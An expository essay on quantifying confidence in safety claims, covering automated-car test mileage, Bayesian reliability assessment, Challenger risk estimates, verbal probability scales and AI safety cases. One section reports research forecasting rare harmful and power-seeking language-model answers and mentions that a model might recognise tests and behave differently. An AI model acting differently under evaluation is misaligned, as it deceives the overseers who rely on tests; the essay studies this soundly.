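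### Comparing automated cars with human drivers

Road deaths are common in total but rare per mile. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, uses the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the bound above, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

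Real cars will have some fatal accidents, and then the comparison takes much longer. Let h be the human death rate per mile and c the cars' rate. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that c is lower than h, the cars need about this many miles:

miles = c × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − c))²

The two constants come from the 95% and the 80%. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the required distance is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the same fleet. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over that distance and the cars about 99, and counts about this large are needed to tell the two rates apart. If the cars are only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

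More frequent events take fewer miles to compare. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. But a lower crash rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, since a car might avoid many minor crashes and still make a rare mistake at high speed.

The estimates in years assume a fleet of 100 cars, which was larger than any known when the report was written. A fleet of 10,000 would cover the 11 billion miles in about five years, but that does not help a regulator who has to decide before the cars go on sale, because the 99 deaths would happen while the evidence was being collected.

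### Conservative Bayesian inference

Besides test results, assessors usually have design reviews, simulations and experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the tests. The assessor states a prior distribution, which describes how likely she thinks each possible failure rate is, and updates it with the results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution. Zhao and colleagues observe that people tend to choose a mathematically convenient curve, which brings in assumptions they may not believe. When the tests contain few failures or none, the conclusion can depend heavily on those assumptions.

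In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure probability is no more than 1 in 100,000", instead of a complete prior distribution. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. The result resembles the cautious end of one of Walley's probability intervals. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) was an early step towards this method.

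Take the shutdown system again. The claim is a failure probability of no more than L = 1 in 10,000. The developers aimed for the stricter goal of G = 1 in 100,000, and the assessor's prior confidence that they achieved it is θ. If the system passes n tests, the worst prior has only two points. It places all the favourable belief exactly at G, where the system has the greatest chance of failing a test while still meeting the goal. It places all the doubt just above L, where the system breaks the claim but is most likely to pass the tests anyway. Bayes' rule then gives:

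confidence in the claim = θ(1 − G)^n / [θ(1 − G)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n]

| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Tests without failure needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

An assessor who can defend 80% therefore needs little more than half of the 30,000 tests in the classical calculation, and her result is a probability that the claim is true. But the saving depends entirely on the 80%, so if that figure is unjustified, the final 95% is too. Assessors often have to rely on experts for such prior beliefs.

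When Zhao and colleagues extended the method to tests that include failures, they also needed the lowest physically possible failure rate as an input. This rate is above zero because even a car with perfect software may have a tyre burst. Without this lower limit, the worst prior could put all of the assessor's belief in the claim on a failure rate of zero. A single observed failure would then rule out that rate and reduce the assessor's confidence in the claim to zero.

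The method can also show how safe operation lowers the expected failure probability in Bloomfield's formula. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop, combines 90% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per mission with a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100, which gives an expected probability of about 1 in 1,000. Suppose the system then completes 1,000 missions without failure. A system that fails once in 100 missions would almost certainly have failed by then. The failure rate that could now add most to the expected probability is about 1 in 1,000, because a system with that rate has better than a one in three chance of surviving 1,000 missions. Even if the whole 10% chance is assigned to that rate, the expected probability falls to about 1 in 25,000.

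A second line of argument, which Strigini calls a "backup claim", can help even before the first mission. If the main claim is wrong, other facts about the design may still support a limit of 1 in 10,000. With the same 10% doubt, the expected probability is then about 1 in 100,000. Safety analyses often contain the material for a backup claim, but analysts don't use it because they treat the main claim as certain.

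A system's safe operation can therefore help justify using it more widely. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes introducing a new type of system on a small scale and using its record of safe operation to support wider use. This limits the harm from an early mistake, but the first users carry a risk that later users do not. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), by the same three researchers, cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong an assessment made before operation can be.

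The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a claim may not give the highest expected number of failures, so the assessor has to choose which quantity matters before looking for the worst case. Someone interested in uninterrupted service might prefer the approach of Salako (2025), who derives the worst-case probability that software will operate without failure in future in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

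Incomplete operating records can also mislead assessors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a program that checks an automated car's driving plan and either allows it or intervenes. An unnecessary intervention makes the car brake, but a missed dangerous plan may lead to a crash. Some logs record only the number of errors, such as four in 50,000 decisions, and not which kind they were. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Taking the worst case over priors covers only the uncertainties that the assessor has included in the model.

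### Whether the tests resemble use

Every calculation so far assumes that test demands arrive in the same mix as demands in service. The program described earlier acts too late if the pressure jumps during a sensor restart, which happens on 1 in 50,000 demands. It has a better than even chance of passing 30,000 representative tests, and the claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands is true. The maker then sells it to a plant with an unreliable electricity supply, where sensors restart a hundred times as often. There it fails once in 500 demands, which is 20 times the claimed limit, even though the program is unchanged and no test was falsified.

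Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert reliability in one environment into reliability in another. A mechanical engineer can test a beam under a heavier load than it will ever carry and expect it to hold in use. Software has no general equivalent of load, because its failures come from particular combinations of events. An assessor can instead narrow the claim to specific conditions. Salako and Muhammad restrict their example to one software version on dry city streets by day, at junctions with traffic lights and within a narrow range of speeds. The assessor then needs a separate argument for rain, or for speeds slightly above that range.

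Tests also have to be independent. If 30,000 tests consist of 300 situations, each repeated 100 times with trivial changes, they may provide little more evidence than 300 tests, and the limit is then about 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extend conservative Bayesian inference to cases where tests may not be independent. The assessor can then include her doubt about independence in the calculation, but she still has to say something about how strong it is.

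Somebody must also judge whether each response was right, which is hard. If the checking program makes a car brake and no accident follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts simulate what would have happened without the intervention, but the simulation may be wrong. Their statistical model does not include errors in these judgements.

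A new version raises the same problem as a new environment. If a company updates its cars every month, even a fleet of 10,000 running day and night drives only about 180 million miles on each version, less than the 275 million needed in the most favourable case. Because a bad repair can make a program much worse, adding up miles from different versions makes sense only if there is some reason to think the updates did no harm.

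Zhao and colleagues offer two partial answers. First, the accident rate may depend mostly on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, that stays the same while other software changes. They treat this only as a first approximation, because new driving software can produce new errors for the subsystem to catch. Second, the assessor can state a joint belief about the failure rates before and after the change. If she can defend a high probability that the new version is no worse, part of the old record still counts as evidence. They reject the popular shortcut of extrapolating how often human drivers have to take over from the car and treating the falling trend as evidence of safety.

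### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

Developers of language models usually test them on hundreds or thousands of queries, but the models then answer billions a day. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 1,000 representative queries. By the 3/n bound, the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3 million in a billion queries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information out of each query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal many times and a harmful answer once. The researchers call the chance of the harmful answer the query's "elicitation probability". They can often calculate it without waiting for the answer to appear, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. This lets them tell which of a thousand refused queries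 were much more likely than others to produce a harmful answer.

The forecast uses the ten highest of these numbers. The researchers assume that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of queries, which extreme value theory gives some reason to expect. The following invented figures show how quickly the risk can then grow if each tenfold increase in queries halves the logarithm.

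| Number of queries | Natural logarithm of the highest probability | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | −8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | −4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | −2 | 1 in 7 |

A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably see no harmful answer, but if the trend holds, 100,000 queries will include one that produces a harmful answer about every seventh time it is asked.

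To check the method, Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to the values for all the queries rather than just the highest ones, underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. They also tested whether a developer's instruction about the model's role could lead it to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The average forecast error in that test was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

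Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten are useful for deciding where to look for trouble, but that margin is wide for a safety case. Some misses were much larger, since the average error on a logarithmic scale in the main test corresponds to a factor of about 50. The forecasts also come without uncertainty ranges, so a developer cannot treat one as an upper limit. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, although it can express the same instructions in many ways. A smaller experiment counted answers that contained a key word. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would produce such answers more than half the time.

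The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of queries, but they lacked the resources to check this. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, so their results cover only extrapolation to more queries of the same kind. In real use the queries change, because attackers adapt theirs to whatever the model refuses and ordinary users find new uses for the model. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, its answers to even the most realistic test queries may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

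## Expert judgement stated in numbers and in words

Experts often have to fill gaps in test records by judging how confident an assessor should be before testing and whether the tests resemble real demands. Statisticians and engineers have developed ways to collect these judgements and, for some kinds of question, to check how good they are.

### Asking several experts

When a group of experts meets to agree on a probability, the most senior or most talkative member may decide the answer. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping answers anonymous. A coordinator sends everyone the same question, collects their answers and reasons, and circulates a summary without names. The experts may then change their answers, and the coordinator repeats the process for a few rounds.

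Suppose four engineers put the shutdown system's probability of failure on demand near 1 in 1,000, and a fifth says 1 in 50 because she knows the valve's supplier recently changed the seals. The others can raise their estimates without embarrassment. But if she gives no reason, she may move towards them only because she is outnumbered, and the group will lose the most useful information any of them had. Agreement in the last round is therefore weak evidence that the figure is right.

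The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance. Each expert first answers perhaps 20 "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows but the expert does not. For each question she gives a low, a middle and a high value. She chooses them so that, in her judgement, the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle value and a 5% chance of being above the high value. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about one of the 20 true answers will be below her low value, about one will be above her high value, and the other 18 will be split about evenly around her middle value.

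Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that an expert who judged her uncertainty perfectly would do at least this badly by chance. If, out of 20 true answers, two fall below an expert's low values, two above her high values and eight in each of the two middle ranges, she scores about 0.6. If five fall in each of the four ranges, half the true answers are outside her limits and she scores about 0.0001. The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, because an expert could otherwise score well with ranges too wide to be useful. An expert whose limits missed half the true answers would have almost no influence on the combined estimate, however eminent she was.

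The experts' weights are useful only if the seed questions test knowledge relevant to the judgement being made. An engineer who predicts valve repairs accurately may know very little about how the control program fails.

### What calibration means and where it stops

An expert is calibrated if her probabilities match how often she is right. Suppose an assessor gives 80% to each of 50 separate claims about equipment, and inspectors later check them all. If she is calibrated, about 40 will be true. If only 30 are true, she is overconfident, and chance is an unlikely explanation, since a calibrated assessor would seldom have fewer than 34 true claims.

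Calibration alone does not make an expert useful. If 1 in 50 valves is faulty, someone who says "2%" about every valve is perfectly calibrated but cannot help decide which valve to replace. A better expert gives some valves a 30% chance of being faulty and others almost none, and faults occur in each group at about the stated rate.

This kind of check needs events that happen often enough to be counted. Suppose the assessor says that each of 100 systems has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of failing this year, when the true chance is 1 in 10,000. She is wrong by a factor of 100, yet there is a 99% chance that no system fails and her record looks perfect. By the 3/n bound, supporting her figure would take about 3 million system-years without a failure.

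In this check, a single failure can be strong evidence against a claim that years of failure-free operation could not have confirmed. If her figure were right, the chance of any failure among the 100 systems in a year would be only 1 in 10,000.

### The estimates for the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had burned through the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the report of the presidential commission under William Rogers, compares estimates by people at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. These ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA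 could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

The best-supported estimate came from counting past failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. The count included the first flights of new designs, when builders were still finding mistakes, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets. Careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. A shuttle had two boosters, so its risk of a booster failure was twice the rate for a single rocket.

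NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no people, and wrote that the probability of success on a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also defended engineering judgement over numerical probability by pointing to NASA's history of success, although they had just rejected the record of uncrewed rockets.

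Opinions about the shuttle's three liquid-fuel main engines differed as much.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers therefore disagreed with each other as well as with the managers. The maker's engineers gave a figure about 30 times lower than those at Marshall did. Combining the opinions would not have helped much, because the choice of averaging method changes the answer by a factor of about eight. If we take the consultant's figure as 1 in 100, the average of the four probabilities is about 1 in 300, but averaging their logarithms, which is also common practice, gives about 1 in 2,300.

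Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so the risk was 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known faults that engineers had not fixed. For the shuttle as a whole, he would say only that the risk was "of the order of a percent".

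Feynman accepted that no practical number of Space Shuttle flights could demonstrate a failure risk as low as 1 in 100,000. But if the true risk was much higher, there should have been near failures, and there had been. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings on several missions, to different depths, and nobody understood why.

### Where the 1 in 100,000 came from

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces the low figure to the Galileo spacecraft, which the shuttle was to launch towards Jupiter. Galileo carried plutonium, and the government required an estimate of the chance that an accident would scatter it. For a first study, published between 1979 and 1982, a contractor found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically at rates between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34. The committee overseeing the contract decided that newer boosters should be assigned lower failure rates and told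 the contractor to assume 1 in 1,000 for each, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 a second contractor, working for the Air Force, re-examined the data and concluded that the rate was around 1 in 100.

NASA then did its own analysis, which the Johnson Space Center published in 1985. Its staff assigned a level to each possible failure listed on their worksheets. They gave level 2 to a fracture of the booster's case or joints, a failure close to the one that later destroyed Challenger. A separate table equated level 2 with the word "remote" and with a chance of 1 in 100,000. Nobody had measured or calculated that chance. Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, still told a congressional committee that the true risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". When asked where the figure came from, he cited engineering judgement, because NASA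 did not think it had the statistics.

NASA lacked the statistics partly because it had chosen not to collect them. According to Haggai Cohen, a former deputy chief engineer, the agency had commissioned a full numerical assessment of the Apollo moon landings, which put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator feared the effect on the public and ended the work. Six of the seven crews sent to land on the moon did so, and all seven returned. The design may have improved after the assessment, but the episode helps to explain why engineers distrusted such numbers. The shuttle programme then relied on judgement and did not log how long many components had run.

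Bloomfield and Rushby use Challenger as an example of managers trusting risk figures that ignored epistemic uncertainty, while engineers had serious doubts about the O-rings in cold weather. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 deserves that criticism, but most of the reasoning Feynman found in the flight reviews was not about probabilities. Officials noted that erosion on an earlier flight had reached one third of an O-ring's radius, and that a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep. They called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the erosion to a crack one third of the way through a bridge beam that was never meant to crack. The design did not allow for any erosion, so finding some meant that the engineers did not understand the joint.

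They also had a formula for predicting the erosion, fitted to data points that included some at twice the predicted value and some at half. With an error of that size, a predicted erosion of one third of the radius could turn out to be two thirds, even without accounting for the unpredictability of the gas jet. A range around the prediction would have given the managers a reason to worry, which the phrase "safety factor" did not.

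### What NASA later calculated

After three decades of flights, NASA used its latest risk model to work out how dangerous the early missions had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell mostly after accidents exposed those causes, and by the end it was almost ten times lower than at the start.

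*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper account of a NASA study with slightly different numbers, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. With risks like these, the shuttle had only about a 10% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. Either NASA was lucky or the later model's estimates are somewhat too high. The model's builders also knew which parts had failed.

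If the later figures are roughly right, the engineers' 1 in 100 was also too low, by about a factor of ten. Better analysis at the time would have corrected only part of this error. Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model what NASA had learned from losing Challenger and a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. They estimate that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would then have shown. If the real risk was 1 in 10, that assessment would have given about 1 in 50. This is still much too low, but it is 2,000 times management's figure and might have changed the decision to let a schoolteacher fly.

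### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

Words can mislead as badly. In early 1961 the CIA was training Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro, and President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to review the plan. Their *Military Evaluation of the Cuban Plan*, dated February 1961, concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". General David Gray, who led the committee that prepared the review, later explained that they had expected readers to take this as "not too good". According to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), the new administration read the mild language as an endorsement. In April about 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Castro's forces defeated them.

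A percentage might not have stopped the invasion, partly because the plan changed after the Chiefs reviewed it. They had reviewed a landing near the town of Trinidad, where the exiles could retreat into the mountains and join guerrillas. A probability for that plan would have been out of date within six weeks, because Kennedy wanted a quieter site and the planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, which lay among swamps 80 miles from the mountains.

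It was also unclear which outcome the phrase referred to. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguished initial military success, which they thought likely, from ultimate success, which would need a large popular uprising or more troops. They had no estimate of how many Cubans would join an uprising. Someone who wrote "30%" would still have had to specify whether it was the chance of holding a beach, starting an uprising or removing Castro.

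Officers who inspected the exiles' training camp in late February did give numerical odds. They put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15 and reported that the attack would fail without surprise. Together these judgements imply that the chance of success was at most about 15%. According to Bates and Rosenbloom, the Chiefs nevertheless told the President that the plan could be expected to achieve initial success. The vague phrase did some harm, but so did the habit of softening bad news for superiors, which requiring numbers would not have fixed.

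### Sherman Kent's table of odds

Ten years earlier, an American intelligence report on Yugoslavia had caused a similar misunderstanding, with less at stake in the end. The March 1951 report called a Soviet-backed attack that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him what odds he had meant. Kent answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members and found that their estimates ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had argued over the text and approved it without noticing that they disagreed about the odds.

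Kent and a colleague tried to assign fixed meanings to phrases expressing probability. Their first scheme had 11 phrases, but the evidence seldom justified such fine distinctions and readers would have missed them. They settled on five, with certainty and impossibility at the ends.

| Phrase | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87% to 99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63% to 87% |
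| Chances about even | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20% to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2% to 12% |

Kent did not think analysts should give odds for every event. He reserved "possible", without any adjective, for important events that analysts knew only to be neither certain nor impossible. In Stirling's terms, these are cases of uncertainty rather than risk. Analysts could use the word to warn readers to prepare for an event without claiming to know its probability, though Kent saw that it would lose its effect if they used it too often.

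Many of his colleagues resisted. These "poets", as he called them, thought that language could convey only a general sense of likelihood, and they disliked giving up expressions such as "may well". He admitted that they had one strong point: many readers are poets too and will not notice that a writer has chosen "probable" with care. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a later CIA survey that found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

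Publishing the definitions does not solve this problem. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave volunteers sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which assigns a numerical range to each of its verbal terms. Even with the definitions available, readers interpreted the terms very differently and tended to place them closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the range appeared beside the term in the sentence. Adding the range takes little effort, and it also works for Kent's poets, because a number in the middle of a sentence is hard to overlook.

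### What rounding to a word costs

Kent cut his scale from 11 grades to five because he thought finer distinctions were unjustified. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested that belief in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts of world events. They rounded the forecasters' percentages as if each forecaster had been limited to a few verbal categories. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even with the set of expressions recommended to American intelligence analysts. The loss was not confined to extreme probabilities or to events in the near future.

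The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, shows how this happens. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, so lower is better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, her average score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part of the score is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for reporting the wrong number. A forecaster who correctly believes 65% but has to write "probable", which Kent's readers would take as 75%, raises her average score from 0.2275 to 0.2375, about 4% worse. The penalty is modest for one forecast, but it recurs and brings no benefit, since writing "65%" is no harder.

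The result is strong evidence that percentages about politics are not always false precision. If the digits had been noise, removing them would have done no harm. The result does not show that every forecaster's digits contain information, and the study used only questions whose answers the researchers could learn fairly soon.

### Probabilities of an AI catastrophe

The same disagreement has reappeared over the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such estimates have no sound basis. Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact by counting past craters and calculating orbits, but for AI there is neither a class of similar events nor an accepted theory from which to calculate. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and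 Kapoor think a government should not restrict people's freedom based on a number that those people have no reason to accept.

The estimates vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The participants exchanged arguments for months, in a more elaborate version of the Delphi method, but the two groups' estimates hardly converged. This suggests that the disagreement came from more than a few missing facts.

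A defender of these numbers can answer that a government, like a company deciding whether to deploy a system, acts on some belief about the risk even if nobody writes it down. Without numbers, a minister might hear "a real but small risk" from both groups and not notice that their estimates differ by a factor of eight. This is a good argument for asking experts for probabilities, but a weaker one for using the median in a cost-benefit calculation, because stating a belief clearly does not make it better founded.

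The range of estimates matters most when the decision changes within it. A measure that imposes little burden, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, may be worthwhile at both 0.38% and 3%, so the government need not decide which figure is right. A long ban on training larger models might be worthwhile at 3% but not at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in this second case, because the policy would depend on the part of the estimate that nobody can defend.

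The answers to some of the institute's shorter-term questions are now known. One was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated the speed of progress. The median superforecaster expected a gold medal in 2035 and the median specialist in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

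The specialists were also the group more worried about extinction, but their result on the mathematics question does not show that their 3% is more accurate. That question tested beliefs about how quickly AI would improve. Extinction also depends on whether very capable systems would try, or be able, to kill everyone, and on what people would do to prevent it, so someone could be right about the pace of improvement and badly wrong about the rest. The miss is still a reason to distrust narrow ranges from either group for when a dangerous capability will appear.

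### From checkable forecasts to rare accidents

The confusion over words is worse for rare accidents. Kent's lowest phrase above impossibility covers 2% to 12%, so his scale has no separate phrases for probabilities below 2%, where the differences matter to safety engineers. If one reader takes "remote" to mean 1 in 50 and another follows NASA's table and takes it to mean 1 in 100,000, their readings differ by a factor of 2,000. The disagreement among Kent's colleagues that so alarmed him was a factor of four.

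Friedman's result carries over much less well. Suppose the true chance of an accident on each flight is 1 in 1,000 and an expert reports 1 in 100,000. By the formula above, this error raises her average Brier score by about one millionth, or 0.1%. Over 10,000 flights, however, she would lead people to expect no accidents when there would be about ten. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent score and still be very bad at making the distinctions a safety case needs. Studies of political forecasts cannot show whether the second digit of a very small probability, or even its number of zeros, is informative.

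Cooke's seed questions have some value as a filter. If an expert's ranges miss the truth half the time on ordinary questions about valves, there is little reason to trust her on extraordinary ones. An expert who passes has shown that she knows how uncertain she is on the ordinary questions, but her estimate of one in a million still needs other support.

Experts can judge a rare event better if the analyst asks them about the frequent events that lead up to it. Nobody could have checked a prediction that the shuttle would fail once in 100,000 flights. But engineers could have predicted before each launch how deeply gas would erode the O-rings, then checked the prediction against the recovered boosters a few days later. Repeated bad predictions would have shown, before any crew was lost, that the engineers did not understand the joint. They would still have needed judgement to estimate how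 likely a given depth of erosion was to destroy the shuttle, and a good record of predicting erosion would have been only indirect evidence for that judgement.

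## Calculating confidence across a whole safety argument

The person who decides whether to use a system needs to know how confident to be in the top claim, which may depend on hundreds of expert judgements, such as whether a test was realistic or a list of hazards complete. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed methods that calculate this confidence from confidence in the parts, working up from the evidence one step at a time. The arithmetic is simple, but the same three judgements can give a confidence of 55% or 99.7% depending on the rule used to combine them, so most of the dispute is about which rule fits which step.

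### From the evidence to the lowest claims

At the bottom of the argument, Bloomfield and Rushby ask the assessor to estimate the probability of the useful claim given the measured claim. For the reactor, she must estimate the probability that the shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 real cooling failures, given that it worked in every simulated one.

Her answer can be high even if the evidence is weak. If she was 95% confident before the tests and 96% confident afterwards, she has learned very little from them. She should therefore also consider how well the evidence separates true claims from false ones. One measure, from the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of this ratio:

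probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if the claim is false

If a bad shutdown system would pass the tests almost as often as a good one, the ratio is close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0. Barrett and colleagues point out that Bloomfield and Rushby's method sets no threshold for such measures, so each assessor must decide how much weight is enough.

### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

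Suppose the assessor is 95% confident in each of the reactor's two subclaims and 90% confident in the side-claim that every demand begins in one of the two listed ways. The product rule multiplies these figures:

confidence in the top claim = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.81

The rule assumes that the parts are independent, so that finding one false would not change her confidence in the others. This assumption is doubtful here if one simulator produced both sets of test records, because both subclaims may be false if the simulator misrepresents the plant.

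The sum of doubts works without this assumption:

doubt about the top claim ≤ 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.20

Adding doubts counts any case where two of them are justified twice, so the sum can overstate the total doubt but never understate it. If no two of the doubts can be justified together, the sum is exact, and the chance that all three parts are true is 80%. If the doubts overlap as much as possible, that chance is 90%, which is the confidence in the weakest part. An assessor who doesn't know how her doubts are related can conclude only that the chance is between 80% and 90%. The top claim might be true even if one of the parts is false, so her confidence in it should be at least 80%.

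Both rules give lower confidence for longer arguments. With 100 parts and 99% confidence in each, the product rule gives 37% and the sum of doubts gives 0%.

### Seven parts of an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to part of a safety case about cyber misuse, which they developed from a template by Goemans and colleagues. The claim is that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its AI system offline. It has three subclaims:

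- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

A side-claim adds that these activities follow each other without delay. The subclaims have their own side-claims, such as the claim that a test of the shutdown protocol resembled a real emergency. The fragment has seven components, and 95% confidence in its conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each. The two rules agree because the doubts are so small. Multiplying seven confidences of 0.993 gives about 0.95, and adding seven doubts of 0.7% gives about 5%.

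For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence supports the three subclaims with probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Doubts about the side-claims reduce these to 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying the reduced probabilities gives a confidence of about 22%. The corresponding doubts in the subclaims are 52%, 19% and 44%, which add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0.

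Barrett and colleagues expect developers to find 99.3% confidence very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future, such as whether executives will switch off a profitable system. Each part needs even higher confidence as the number of parts grows. According to Graydon and Holloway, a full argument may have thousands of reasoning steps and citations of evidence. With only 1,000 parts, 95% confidence overall would require about 99.995% in each. Barrett and colleagues add that an argument might reach higher overall confidence if several independent lines of evidence support the same claim.

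### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities at the bottom of the argument with a Delphi process in which copies of a language model replace the experts. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies estimated probabilities in rounds, stopping when the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points or after the fifth round. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds.

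They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans could use more recent information. But its probabilities were less extreme, and as the example of the faulty valves showed, a forecaster can be well calibrated and still be of little help in telling cases apart.

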